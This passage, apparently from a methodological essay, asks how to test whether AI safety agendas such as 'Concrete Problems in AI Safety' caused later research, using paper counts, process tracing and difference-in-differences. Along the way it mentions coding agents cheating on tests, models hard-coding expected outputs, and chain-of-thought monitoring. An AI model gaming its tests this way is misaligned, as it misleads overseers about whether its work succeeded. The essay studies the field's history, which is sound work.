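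That difference is relevant to reward hacking. If the 2016 list had been the main influence, reinforcement learning researchers could have acted on it from 2017 onwards, when their field was growing. The recent run of tests came instead with the surge in language models.

Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning signature has four criteria, all based on publication counts:

- The topic first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
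- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set the thresholds using data up to 2021, applied them to 223 topics in 2022, and checked whether each topic's yearly count at least tripled at some point from 2023 to 2025.

| | Tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Met all four criteria | 19 | 52 |
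| Failed at least one | 11 | 141 |

Of the flagged topics, 27% tripled, compared with 7% of unflagged topics and 13.5% of all topics. The signature flagged 19 of the 30 topics that tripled, or 63%. This is clearly better than chance, but most of the flagged topics did not triple. Predicting that no topic would triple would have been right for 87% of topics, while the signature was right for 72%.

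The test also had two weaknesses. Khanbayov and Kurban designed the criteria after studying five past surges, and two of these, language models and a graphics technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, took off during the test period. Tripling is also a fairly low bar. The five conferences together published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic needed to raise its share by only about a third to triple its paper count.

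The study still gives a useful benchmark. Suppose a 2022 agenda had listed ten topics that all met the four criteria. About three would be expected to triple by 2025 even if nobody had read the agenda, so three topics tripling would be no evidence of influence. Six or seven would be more suggestive, although the agenda's authors might have known about unpublished work that the counts missed.

An agenda may have influenced a topic even if the topic's growth was predictable. The agenda could have added papers to a topic that was already growing, or an older agenda could have started the growth that the signature detected. Unpredicted growth also doesn't show that an agenda was responsible. Interpretability grew 4.4-fold, but the method didn't flag it because the term was too old to pass the first criterion. The spread of language models is an obvious alternative explanation for that growth.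 Emergent misalignment had no earlier papers to count, so this kind of method could not have predicted its rise.

### Whether an early list prepares people

The best reply to the common-cause account is that the arrival of new models explains when an experiment became possible, but not why anyone recognised what they were seeing. When a coding agent cheated on its tests in 2025, engineers could have treated it as a bug and just fixed the test. The 2016 list had already described such behaviour as a general safety problem, likely to get worse as systems improved at finding loopholes. People who knew this idea may have started research sooner and asked better questions. If so, the list's main effect would have been to shorten the delay between the model and the research, which is hard to observe.

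A shared name is weak evidence for this reply, because people can pick up a term without learning anything else from the list. A later paper that used a method or test from the list would be better evidence, as would people who kept working on the subject while there was little to test.

For reward hacking there is some of each, mostly from before the recent surge. Amodei and colleagues had proposed more realistic tests of agents that can distort their own perception. In one of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, an agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can step on a square that makes them all look watered. Steinhardt, an author of the 2016 list, co-wrote one of the two papers from 2022, on the effects of badly specified rewards. *Countdown-Code* cites that paper.

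The newer tests seem to draw more on programming benchmarks. *Shallow Beliefs* uses 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases, which a model can pass by quitting before the tests run or by hard-coding the expected outputs. This setup is based on an existing benchmark for language models. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) does cite the 2016 list, but only for the claim that reward hacking is a central obstacle to alignment.

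Chain-of-thought monitoring is a better example. In a 2022 post, Lanham pointed out that researchers can edit a model's written reasoning as well as read it, which helps them test whether the reasoning causes the answer. Lanham was first author of one of the 2023 papers, which described doing this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues recommended the same kind of test for reasoning models and cited that paper. Lanham had also thanked two of Korbak's co-authors, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans, for conversations in 2022. The idea therefore did reach the later agenda, though perhaps more through Lanham's experiments than through her post.

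Emergent misalignment is the hardest case for the reply, since it surprised even the people who discovered it. It was probably on nobody's list, but the discovery still drew on earlier safety research, as Betley and colleagues adapted their insecure code from a dataset that Hubinger and colleagues had used in 2024.

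## Evidence from drafts, grants, authors and interviews

Counts of papers can show that a topic grew when AI models changed, but explaining why a team started a project takes dated records from the people involved. Scalable oversight, the item in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* about goals that are impractical to check frequently, is a good test case. A year after the agenda appeared, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper whose experiments closely resemble those the item had asked for. The paper described an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies later used to train chatbots, so if the agenda led to the paper, its effect was very large.

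### The proposal and the paper

Amodei and colleagues described what they called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. They were most interested in a version where the agent can ask to see the reward when that would help it learn. They suggested training a model to predict the reward, first on simple control tasks and then on Atari games. They then wanted to move to a task with a more complex reward, such as robot locomotion, where a person might supply the reward directly.

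Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function *r̂* that would account for the answers, while the agent learned to collect as much of that predicted reward as it could. The network's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first clip was

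$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

*σ*<sup>1</sup> and *σ*<sup>2</sup> are the two clips, and *o<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are what the agent observed and did at moment *t*. Two clips with the same total reward each have a 50% chance of winning. As the gap between the totals grows, the clip with the higher total becomes more likely to win, much as with Elo ratings in chess.

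With 700 comparisons, agents on eight simulated robot tasks did nearly as well as agents that saw the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert. But a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

The 2016 proposal includes pole balancing, Atari, robot locomotion and human feedback. The main difference is that the agent in the proposal sometimes sees its true reward, while the 2017 agent had only the comparisons.

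### Tests for a single case

Political scientists who want to explain one event, such as the outbreak of a war, can't rerun it either. One method they use instead is process tracing. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what records each would probably have left, and looks for those records.

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, gave two of the tests their usual names. A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. For example, if an agenda gave a researcher an idea, the researcher can't have had the idea before seeing the agenda. Failing this test rules out the claim, but passing it proves little, because most other researchers hadn't had the idea by then either. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true, such as an email from July 2016 in which someone forwards the agenda and suggests running its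 Atari experiment. The lack of such an email means little, since people often start projects in conversation.

Most records fall somewhere between these extremes, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them. Let *L* be the claim that the agenda led to the work, *D* the claim that it labelled work already under way, and *E* a record that somebody has found. Then

$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(D\mid E)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(D)}\times\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid D)}$$

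The left side is the odds after seeing the record. They equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by how many times more probable the record is under one claim than under the other.

Suppose a historian starts with even odds and then finds a project proposal from four months before an agenda came out. She gives such a proposal a probability of 0.1 if the agenda led to the work, because the team might have shelved its plan until the agenda revived it. If the agenda labelled existing work, she puts the probability at 0.6, since many teams never write a proposal. (All of these numbers are invented.) The new odds are

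$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.6}=\frac{1}{6}$$

She should now think there is a six in seven chance that the agenda described work already under way, and a one in seven chance that it directed new work.

That figure assumes only two explanations, but a common cause could be a third. If she had thought all three equally likely, and a common cause also gave the proposal a probability of 0.6, the odds would be 1 to 6 to 6, and the chance that the agenda led would fall to one in thirteen.

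It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. In a footnote to the oversight item, Amodei and colleagues write that the discussion of semi-supervised learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of them. In a later section, they credit informal writings by two of them with inspiring parts of the paper. The essay appeared on Paul Christiano's blog, which is one of those two sets of writings, so on the oversight item the second acknowledgement mostly repeats the first. If each acknowledgement had the same likelihoods as the invented proposal, multiplying them would give odds of 1 to 36, which would overstate the evidence.

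### What each kind of record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier essay | Somebody had the idea by that date | That anyone meant to test it |
| Grant application | What a researcher wanted money for | What the researcher then did |
| Code history | When programming began and who joined later | Why it began, or any planning before it |
| Preprint date | A date by which the paper existed | When the work started |
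| Circulated draft | Who could have known the agenda early | Whether it changed their plans |
| Acknowledgements | Who commented and who paid | What the readers took from it |
| Planning document | What a team intended at the time | Whether an outside suggestion prompted the plan |
| Interview | Reasons nobody wrote down | Exact dates, or reasons free of hindsight |

An agenda can influence people before it is published, because drafts circulate. Amodei and colleagues thank nine people for detailed feedback and another twenty for discussions and comments. If one of those 29 people had started a project in April 2016, the project would seem to predate the agenda, although a draft or a conversation about it could have prompted the project.

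The opposite mistake is to credit an agenda with a paper that came out soon afterwards, when the paper's authors had probably begun work before the agenda was published. A reader could make either mistake about two papers from late 2016.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that receives a fixed penalty each time it asks to see its reward. This is very close to the version of the oversight problem in which the agent requests rewards. They presented the work at a NeurIPS 2016 workshop, about six months after the agenda came out. Krueger knew about the agenda, since he was one of the nine people who had given detailed feedback on it, but he and his co-authors do not cite it. They trace their motivation to earlier research, including a 2014 paper on learning rewards from human ratings of a robot's grasp. Three of the four also had a 2015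 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research. The draft agenda might have shaped the project, or the project might already have been part of the work the grant funded.

The paper also shows that preprint dates can be misleading. It did not appear on a preprint server until November 2020, so sorting papers by preprint date would place it more than three years after the human-preferences paper, which cites it.

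The second example, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues, came out in December 2016 and presented what they called the first algorithm for the problem. The algorithm learns from situations where a reward is available, then infers a reward for a wider range of situations where none is. Amodei and colleagues thank Finn, among others, for discussions. The paper uses the same name for the problem as the agenda, but its experiments rely on a technique that Finn and others had published before the agenda. The name could therefore have come from the agenda or from Christiano's essay, even if much of the technical work did not.

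### Where the oversight item came from

The human-preferences paper came out in June 2017, twelve months after the agenda, so the timing allows for influence. But Christiano was the paper's first author, and the agenda's discussion of the problem was largely based on his own essay, so the claim that the agenda's publication gave him the idea fails a hoop test.

The essay's date matters less for this test than for whether the essay counts as a separate source. The agenda's reference list dates Christiano's blog to 2015, but he could have added any particular essay later. If he wrote this one while the six authors were preparing the agenda, it is closer to an early draft of the section than to independent prior work. Writing the agenda might then have helped him develop the idea, though he could not have got it from the published version.

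Christiano's grant is better evidence that he was interested in the problem before the agenda. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that a 2015 award from the Future of Life Institute supported him. This seems to be the $50,000 grant listed in the institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. He proposed to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved, which would keep some human control without asking a person about every decision. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, most of the funded projects were to start by September 2015, nine months before the agenda.

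The grant shows that Christiano wanted to make human oversight more efficient, but not that he planned to have people compare clips or to use Atari games. The date of the award is easy to mistake, because Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, describes it on a page from 30 September 2016. Someone who took that for the award date would wrongly conclude that the money came after the agenda.

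Christiano and colleagues credit their method to papers that predate the 2016 agenda. They say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors, from 2012 and 2014, and they based their way of asking for comparisons on another 2012 paper. Their main contribution was to make this kind of learning work with large neural networks and much more complex behaviour. They cite the 2016 agenda, alongside a book and a magazine article, for the worry that an agent's goals may not match people's values, and again for the strange behaviour that can follow when an agent pursues an incomplete reward. For example, one of their agents learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies could be very long.

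The close match between the experiments is very weak evidence that the agenda led to the paper, because a match would be about as likely if Christiano had written down experiments he already hoped to run. A common cause would also produce much of the match. Christiano later told TIME that the project used simulated robots and games because reinforcement learning with neural networks worked best there. Many researchers looking for a test in 2016 would have made the same choice.

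Christiano also told TIME that he had been thinking about alignment for a long time, and that learning from human feedback stood out as an early and natural step. His slides from January 2017, five months before the paper, partly support this (Christiano, 2017). They list expert feedback as one way to carry out the first step of a longer plan, in which a person trains a weak agent, works with it to reach better decisions, and repeats the process. They also list semi-supervised learning among the problems to solve.

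The slides still date from after the agenda, so they can't show that he thought of feedback in this way before June 2016. They link to a public code repository for the plan, and the dates of changes to it could be more informative, especially if any came before the agenda. Records from closer to the paper add very little. In its March 2017 newsletter, MIRI (2017) mentioned that Christiano had named reward learning as one of three research directions, but by then the experiments were presumably well under way.

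### Whether publication brought in collaborators

Christiano already had the idea, but the 2017 paper has six authors. Publishing the agenda might have led some of the others to join or persuaded their employers to support the project.

Amodei was also an author of both documents, so he didn't need publication to learn about the problem. But working on the agenda with Christiano could have led the two to run the experiments together, which would be an effect of writing the agenda rather than publishing it. Christiano did a small part of his work on the agenda at OpenAI, and in August 2016 Conn introduced Amodei as someone who had recently moved there from Google. TIME says that Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, which may be when he became a permanent employee, but that date leaves out his earlier work there.

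The other half of the collaboration, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, is harder to explain. Legg had commented on the agenda before it was published. Leike had been at Oxford, where he co-wrote the 2016 paper on agents that give up some reward to see their rewards, so he was already working on a similar problem. He could have read the published agenda or heard about it from Krueger, his co-author. In 2018 he co-wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which lists the agenda among eight works whose problem definitions it builds on. This suggests that he found the agenda useful, but not that it had led him to this work two years earlier.

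*Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) announced the result as a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. The paper thanks OpenAI and DeepMind for encouraging the collaboration but does not explain how it began. Krakovna and Orseau commented on drafts of both the agenda and the paper, so ideas could easily have passed between these researchers without a public document.

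The first messages between DeepMind and OpenAI about the project would be the most useful evidence. If someone at DeepMind wrote to OpenAI in the autumn of 2016 to propose the Atari experiment from the published agenda, publication probably brought in collaborators. If Legg and Christiano had already discussed the experiment while Legg was commenting on a draft, publication contributed little to the collaboration. On the evidence so far, the oversight item mostly described a line of thought Christiano was already pursuing. Publication may have made it easier to find partners, and so led to the paper somewhat sooner.

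### What interviews add

Interviews are often the only evidence of why people started a project, but memory and self-interest can distort the answers. Once an agenda is famous, a researcher may remember an earlier project as part of it. The agenda's authors have a reason to remember it as influential, while people who took up its suggestions may prefer to remember the ideas as their own.

Christiano's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast shows how hard it can be to tell which answer serves a researcher's interests. The host credited him with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback and asked how he had picked such a useful problem. Christiano replied that he had expected the technique to arrive at some point anyway, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". His answer seems more believable because it turns down credit. But the technique also made chatbots more useful as products,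 and a safety researcher might find it more comfortable to believe that this would have happened without him.

He was talking about the effect of his research, not of the agenda. But if he is right, the agenda could at most have made the technique arrive sooner, even if it had prompted the whole project.

Interviewers can reduce these problems by asking how a project began before they mention the agenda. A researcher who brings it up unprompted gives better evidence than one who agrees, when asked, that it was an influence. TIME happened to do this when it asked Christiano to describe how the technique developed. He talked about his own thinking on alignment and about researchers, especially in robotics, who had worked on learning goals from people, but he didn't mention the 2016 agenda. The omission is only weak evidence against the claim that the agenda led the work, because TIME condensed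 the interview and people rarely name their own paper as the source of their idea.

Dated plans are a useful check on what people remember. An interviewer could ask Leike, Martic and Tom Brown, the sixth author, what they intended to work on in the spring of 2016, and then ask for a proposal, an email or slides from that time. Separate interviews would be best, so that they don't settle on a shared story. Transcripts need checking too. The punctuation in the one Conn published makes it seem that Christiano comes from Stanford and Jacob Steinhardt from OpenAI, but the agenda lists Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford.

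Interviews from before an agenda avoid hindsight about it, because nobody could have adjusted the account to fit a paper that didn't exist yet. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) records the main points of an interview that took place 13 months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out.

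## Comparing listed topics with unlisted ones

Drafts, grants and interviews can show how one project began, but they take a long time to collect and many never become public. Publication counts are easier to get and cover every topic. If an agenda directed research, the number of publications on its topics should have grown more after its release than the number on similar topics it left out.

### How difference-in-differences works

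Counting papers on the listed topics before and after an agenda is misleading when the whole field is growing. Comparing listed and unlisted topics only after publication is misleading too, because the listed topics may always have been larger. Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by taking the growth of the listed topics and subtracting the growth of the unlisted ones over the same period. Economists usually write it as

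$$Y_{kt}=\alpha_k+\gamma_t+\delta\,(L_k\times A_t)+\varepsilon_{kt}$$

*Y<sub>kt</sub>* is the number of papers on topic *k* in year *t*. The topic effect, *α<sub>k</sub>*, covers anything that makes a topic permanently larger or smaller than others. The year effect, *γ<sub>t</sub>*, covers anything that adds the same amount to every topic in a given year, such as a bigger conference. *L<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the agenda lists the topic and 0 if it doesn't, and *A<sub>t</sub>* is 1 after the agenda's publication and 0 before. Their product is 1 only for listed topics after publication, so its coefficient, *δ*, is the extra growth of listed topics compared with unlisted ones. *ε<sub>kt</sub>* is what the other terms don't explain.

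*δ* measures the agenda's effect only if both groups would have grown by the same amount had the agenda not been published, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups grew similarly before publication. An earlier difference in growth, called a pre-trend, makes the assumption hard to believe.

Here is an example with invented counts over three equal periods. The agenda comes out after the second.

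| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on listed topics | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Papers on unlisted topics | 125 | 200 | 400 |
| Growth factor, listed | | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Growth factor, unlisted | | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Listed factor ÷ unlisted factor | | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The listed topics gain 300 papers after the agenda is published, which is the naive estimate of the agenda's effect. The unlisted topics gain 200, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 300 − 200 = 100. The comparison looks fair because both groups had 200 papers just before publication.

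But the listed topics were already outgrowing the others by a factor of 1.25 before the agenda existed. If that trend had continued without the agenda, they would have reached 200 × 2 × 1.25 = 500 papers, which is the number they actually reached. The earlier trend therefore accounts for the agenda's apparent effect of 100 papers.

The estimated effect of the agenda depends on whether growth is measured in papers or in proportional terms. In the second period the listed topics gained 100 papers and the unlisted ones 75, a gap of 25. Subtracting that gap from the later one still credits the agenda with 75 papers, while the same comparison in proportional terms credits it with none. Proportional growth is usually the better guide for a research topic, because a topic with more researchers can train more students, but the analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results. Even if the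 trend before the agenda was steady, the agenda may have had an effect, because fast growth often slows down and the agenda may have kept it going.

When authors list topics that are already growing quickly, those topics will outgrow unlisted ones both before and after publication, even if nobody reads the list. Such topics are easy to justify including, and Khanbayov and Kurban found that they are also more likely than others to keep growing.

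Unpublished work is a harder problem. If authors list topics because they know of projects that haven't yet produced papers, paper counts for listed and unlisted topics can run parallel until the agenda is published and then diverge, just as they would if the agenda had real influence. Authors who look for neglected topics can also make an agenda seem more influential than it was. If they pick a topic after two years with unusually few papers, its count will probably recover whether they list it or not.

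### Separating an agenda from other events of the same year

Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, applied the method to 318,061 papers from 39 AI conferences and similar venues. To measure the impact of a whole technical topic, they used its emergence as the event. For deep learning, the treated group was every paper tagged with "neural network" and the control group was every other paper. They dated deep learning's emergence to 2012, when a neural network greatly improved accuracy in a well-known image-recognition contest, and compared 2007–2011 with 2013–2017.

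Their measure of relative growth is

$$\log_2\frac{C_{\text{treated, after}}}{C_{\text{treated, before}}}-\log_2\frac{C_{\text{control, after}}}{C_{\text{control, before}}}$$

where *C* is the count for that group and period. Using logarithms means comparing growth factors, as in the last row of the example, and not numbers of papers.

They report that deep learning raised publications by 42.15% in computer vision and 35.31% in language processing, but by only about 4% to 6% in the other four fields. The average increase across all six was 16.35%. For the interpretability of machine learning models, which they dated to 2016, the average increase was 5.26%, mostly from computer vision. They conclude that deep learning had 3.1 times the impact of interpretability.

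These figures are less reliable than they appear. Ochiai and Matsuo tested for parallel trends in deep learning over the ten years to 2011, and most of the fields failed the test, though classical AI passed. The largest estimates therefore come from fields where papers on neural networks were already following a different trend. They report no such test for interpretability. The same deep learning figures also appear twice, once as changes in publications and once under a caption about citations between fields, although the text gives a different formula for each, so it is unclear what the factor of 3.1 compares.

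The date is a bigger difficulty, because several events in 2016 may have spurred work on interpretability. Ochiai and Matsuo chose that year because LIME, a popular tool for explaining a model's predictions, appeared then. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also came out in 2016, and *Mind the Gap!* says that interpretability emerged from it. Toner and Acharya's CSET study of citation clusters, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), suggests that the European Union's data-protection law of 2016 may also have sped up European work on interpretability, because it might give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

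The calculation gives the same 5.26% whether the growth is credited to the tool, the agenda or the law. At best, it measures how much faster a topic grew than the rest of AI after a chosen date. Linking that growth to one event also requires comparing people the event affected with people it didn't. For the law, the obvious comparison is between Europe and the United States. In Toner and Acharya's data, the EU came a close second to the United States on interpretability, which fits their suggestion but doesn't confirm it.

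### Definitions that already include later growth

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. He wanted to find "catalysts", papers whose descendants redirect later research. A program sorted the papers into 113 topics by the wording of their titles and abstracts and left a third unassigned. In Huang's main result, topic initiators, one type of catalyst, preceded growth in their topic's share of the conference at 7.55 times the rate of matched controls.

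That sounds like strong evidence that individual papers start research trends. But a paper *i* counts as a topic initiator if

$$\frac{\frac13\sum_{y=y_i+1}^{y_i+3}\text{share}(T_i,y)}{\frac12\sum_{y=y_i-2}^{y_i-1}\text{share}(T_i,y)}\ \ge\ 2$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the year of the paper, *T<sub>i</sub>* is its topic, and share(*T<sub>i</sub>*, *y*) is the fraction of ICLR papers on that topic in year *y*. The numerator is the topic's average share over the next three years, and the denominator is its average share over the previous two. A paper is an initiator only if its topic's average share at least doubled. The controls are papers from the same year, on other topics, that did not meet this condition.

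So the finding is partly built into the definition. Topics with initiators grew 5.91-fold on average, while the controls' topics shrank to 0.78 of their earlier share. With those controls, the ratio could not have been below 2 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.6, even if no paper had influenced anything. If luck alone caused five of twenty topics to triple their share while the other fifteen stayed level, papers in the lucky five would "precede" growth at three times the rate of the rest.

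The formula also uses nothing about a paper except its topic and year, so every paper on a topic in a given year gets the same result. An unremarkable submission counts as an initiator alongside whichever paper started the trend, if any did. Huang ran a second comparison that matched papers on citations, acceptance and year, and the ratio fell only to 6.31. A simpler comparison with a wider pool of controls gave a ratio of about three. Neither comparison changes the definition, so neither can show that the papers caused the growth, though the design can identify which topics grew quickly and by how much.

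Historians of AI safety could easily make the same mistake. Some agendas are famous partly because their topics later grew, so a study limited to famous agendas selects for that growth. Deciding what an item covered after seeing which papers became important creates the same bias, because a vague item on "oversight" can then be read to include whatever succeeded.

### How topic boundaries change the counts

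Adversarial examples show how much can depend on such decisions. These are inputs deliberately altered to make an AI system fail, such as a photograph of a school bus with tiny changes that make a program classify it as an ostrich. Toner and Acharya found three clusters of papers on robustness. The largest contained 4,406 of the 6,154 papers and was almost entirely about adversarial examples. Robustness papers were very rare before 2014 and began to increase rapidly around 2017.

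*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed distributional shift among its five problems but not adversarial examples, though both concern systems that fail on unusual inputs. If an analyst counts them together, work on the agenda's topics grows rapidly soon after 2016. If the analyst treats adversarial examples as an unlisted topic, the comparison group grows rapidly instead, and the agenda seems to have slowed work on its own topics. Neither result would be strong evidence of the agenda's effect, because the two papers that introduced adversarial examples came out before it, in 2014 and 2015.

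Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, come closest to counting listed and unlisted topics side by side. They searched three databases for papers up to 2019. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth and adversarial robustness grew strongly, while reward hacking and distributional shift were still emerging. At face value, the two topics left off the 2016 list did better than the two on it.

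Juric and colleagues' searches were not equally strict, though. A paper on adversarial robustness only had to contain the phrase "adversarial examples", while one on distributional shift had to contain that phrase, the words "artificial intelligence", and either "generalization" or "safety". A paper that used the term "machine learning" but not "artificial intelligence" would therefore not count as work on distributional shift. They adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results were relevant, but that figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers they missed. They had no search for side effects or scalable oversight. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because people use the term across machine learning, and their keywords don't include "side effects" either.

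A review's results depend on where it searches as well as what it searches for. *AI Safety for Everyone* began with 2,783 papers, mostly from two databases of peer-reviewed work, and kept 383. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compared AI safety with AI ethics using an expanded set of 1,780 safety papers, which included work from 35 organisations and from individual researchers. Some of the increase is new work, since the earlier search ended in November 2023 and the later one in July 2025, but much of it probably comes from the change of sources, because the earlier review left out most preprints. Both reviews exclude blog posts, where a good deal of AI safety research appears.

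*AI Safety for Everyone* also required a paper's stated motivation to include a clear need for safe AI. That criterion is reasonable for a literature review, but in a test of an agenda's influence it would count existing work as growth when researchers had only relabelled it as safety research.

The number of papers can also shrink quickly as filters become stricter. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers collected papers on language models and generative AI, then looked for those on safety and reliability. A keyword filter roughly halved the collection, and a further step removed about two-thirds of what remained, leaving 1,178 papers. They added many OpenAI and Anthropic publications from the companies' websites because the main database covered them poorly. Without these additions, a topic studied mostly inside companies would have seemed neglected.

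ETO, a research-data project that works with CSET's analysts, finds AI safety papers with a trained classifier and a deliberately broad definition that includes bias and explainability. Its data is risky for before-and-after comparisons because ETO's staff used publication year as one clue in the rules that labeled the classifier's training examples. That may help to find safety papers, since most are recent, but it could also make the field appear to grow faster than it did. ETO asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

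CSET updated its map of science after Toner and Acharya did their analysis but before they published it, and the clusters they had described no longer existed in the same form. Their estimates of relevance also vary. For one cluster of 1,352 papers on learning from people, the relevant share is 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix, a difference of more than 300 papers.

### A test for an AI safety agenda

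Nobody appears to have run a difference-in-differences test on an AI safety agenda. The best model for one is *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021), which tested whether topics grow faster after a scientist known for work on them wins a prize. The study linked 405 prizes to 11,539 topics and matched each topic with five others from the same discipline. For ten years before the prize, the two groups' growth was statistically indistinguishable on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers. Ten years after it, the prizewinning topics were producing about 40% more papers than the matched ones and attracting 37% more newcomers.

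Jin and colleagues present this as a statistical link, not as proof that prizes cause growth. A committee may reward a topic that insiders already expect to grow quickly, just as an agenda may list one. But their design would remove the pre-trend in the invented example, because it would compare each listed topic with topics that had been growing just as fast.

In a version for agendas, researchers should write definitions of every topic, listed and unlisted, before counting papers. They should also save a fixed copy of the dataset so that an update can't change the topics partway through. The definitions should describe the problem rather than rely on its name, because names change. For reward hacking, Juric and colleagues also searched for "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "reward gaming", but missed "specification gaming", which Toner and Acharya included. Readers could judge a sample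 of abstracts, with the dates and distinctive terms removed, only on whether each one addresses the problem. If renamed work still counts as new, the error can be double, because a paper that moves from an unlisted topic to a listed one adds one to the listed count and takes one from the unlisted count, raising the estimated difference by two.

Matching would be harder than it was for prizes because many AI safety topics don't have ten years of earlier papers. The topic of side effects had so few papers before 2016 that almost any tiny topic would match it. Paper counts need support from other signs of activity, such as workshop talks and grants. The matched topics should also depend on the same kinds of AI model as the listed ones, so that a common cause would raise activity in both. For the 2016 agenda, it would make sense to stop counting in about 2019, before large language models changed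 the field, although that leaves little time for slow projects to appear.

Researchers can check the comparison with little extra work by using a false publication date. They pretend that the agenda came out two or three years earlier and repeat the calculation using only papers from before the real date. If they find an "effect" of an agenda that didn't exist yet, the listed and unlisted topics were already diverging. In the invented example, a false date after the first period gives the same factor of 1.25 as the real one.

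A researcher can also compare the real list with false lists drawn from the same pool of topics. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economics research, used a similar test. It randomly reassigned 169 of 373 American universities to the treated group 100,000 times to see how often chance produced a result like the one it found. With five listed topics and 25 matched ones, there are 142,506 possible lists of five, so a researcher could try them all. If the real list shows more growth than nearly all the others, its topics grew unusually fast. That wouldn't show why, because the agenda's topics weren't chosen at random.

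The most informative comparison would be with items that were considered for an agenda but left out. Jin and colleagues cite a study of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize, in which Borjas and Doran compared the winners with contenders who had similar records. The congress that awards the medal has said that past winners were only a selection from a larger group whose impact was at least as great. Finding the contenders for an agenda would mean getting early drafts or meeting notes. Items cut to save space would make a good comparison, but not items cut because too many people were already working on them or because nobody knew how to start. Expert groups that score their candidates, as in the health exercises that Rudan reviewed, could publish the scores so that others could easily compare the items just above the cut-off with those just below.

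An agenda may also influence the topics it doesn't list, which is a problem if they serve as the comparison group. Suppose an agenda moves 30 papers' worth of work from unlisted topics to listed ones. Listed topics gain 30 and unlisted ones lose 30, so the estimated effect is 60 papers, although the field has produced no extra research. Conversely, if people who read about reward hacking go on to study a related unlisted problem, the comparison group grows and the agenda's influence looks too small. A second comparison group from a more distant part of machine learning would help reveal both errors, as would checking what individual researchers worked on before.

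For the same reason, the number of people who start publishing on a topic may be a better outcome than the number of papers. In the prize study, nearly half the newcomers were publishing for the first time. An agenda that brought in many such people is less likely to have only moved established researchers between topics. If the number of newcomers does jump, researchers could then use dated records from a few of them to test whether the agenda contributed.

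Citations are a poor outcome measure, partly because people cite famous agendas out of courtesy. In CSET's map, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was in a mixed cluster on AI's future, not with the technical work on robustness or reward learning. It was the cluster's second most-cited work, behind Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, and only about 41% of the cluster seemed relevant to AI safety. The fourth most-cited work was a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Toner and Acharya think many people cite for one remark, that what is hard for people is often easy for computers and vice versa. Citations also take time to build up, and the data on recent papers is less complete. Huang could match 98.8% of the 2017 ICLR papers to a citation database, but only 70.9% of those from 2025.

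### Why five items are too few

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists only five items, so even a perfectly designed comparison would have difficulty detecting an effect. Suppose researchers check whether each item outgrew its matched topics. If the agenda had no effect, each item would have about an even chance of doing so. All five would then succeed by luck about 3% of the time, and at least four would succeed about 19% of the time. By the usual standard, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, only five out of five would count as evidence.

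Even if an agenda had a real effect, all five of its items would rarely outgrow their matches. In the prize study, which found a large average effect, only 60% of the prizewinning topics did. If the same were true of agenda items, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%, so the test would miss the effect more than nine times out of ten. The test would need about 160 items to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

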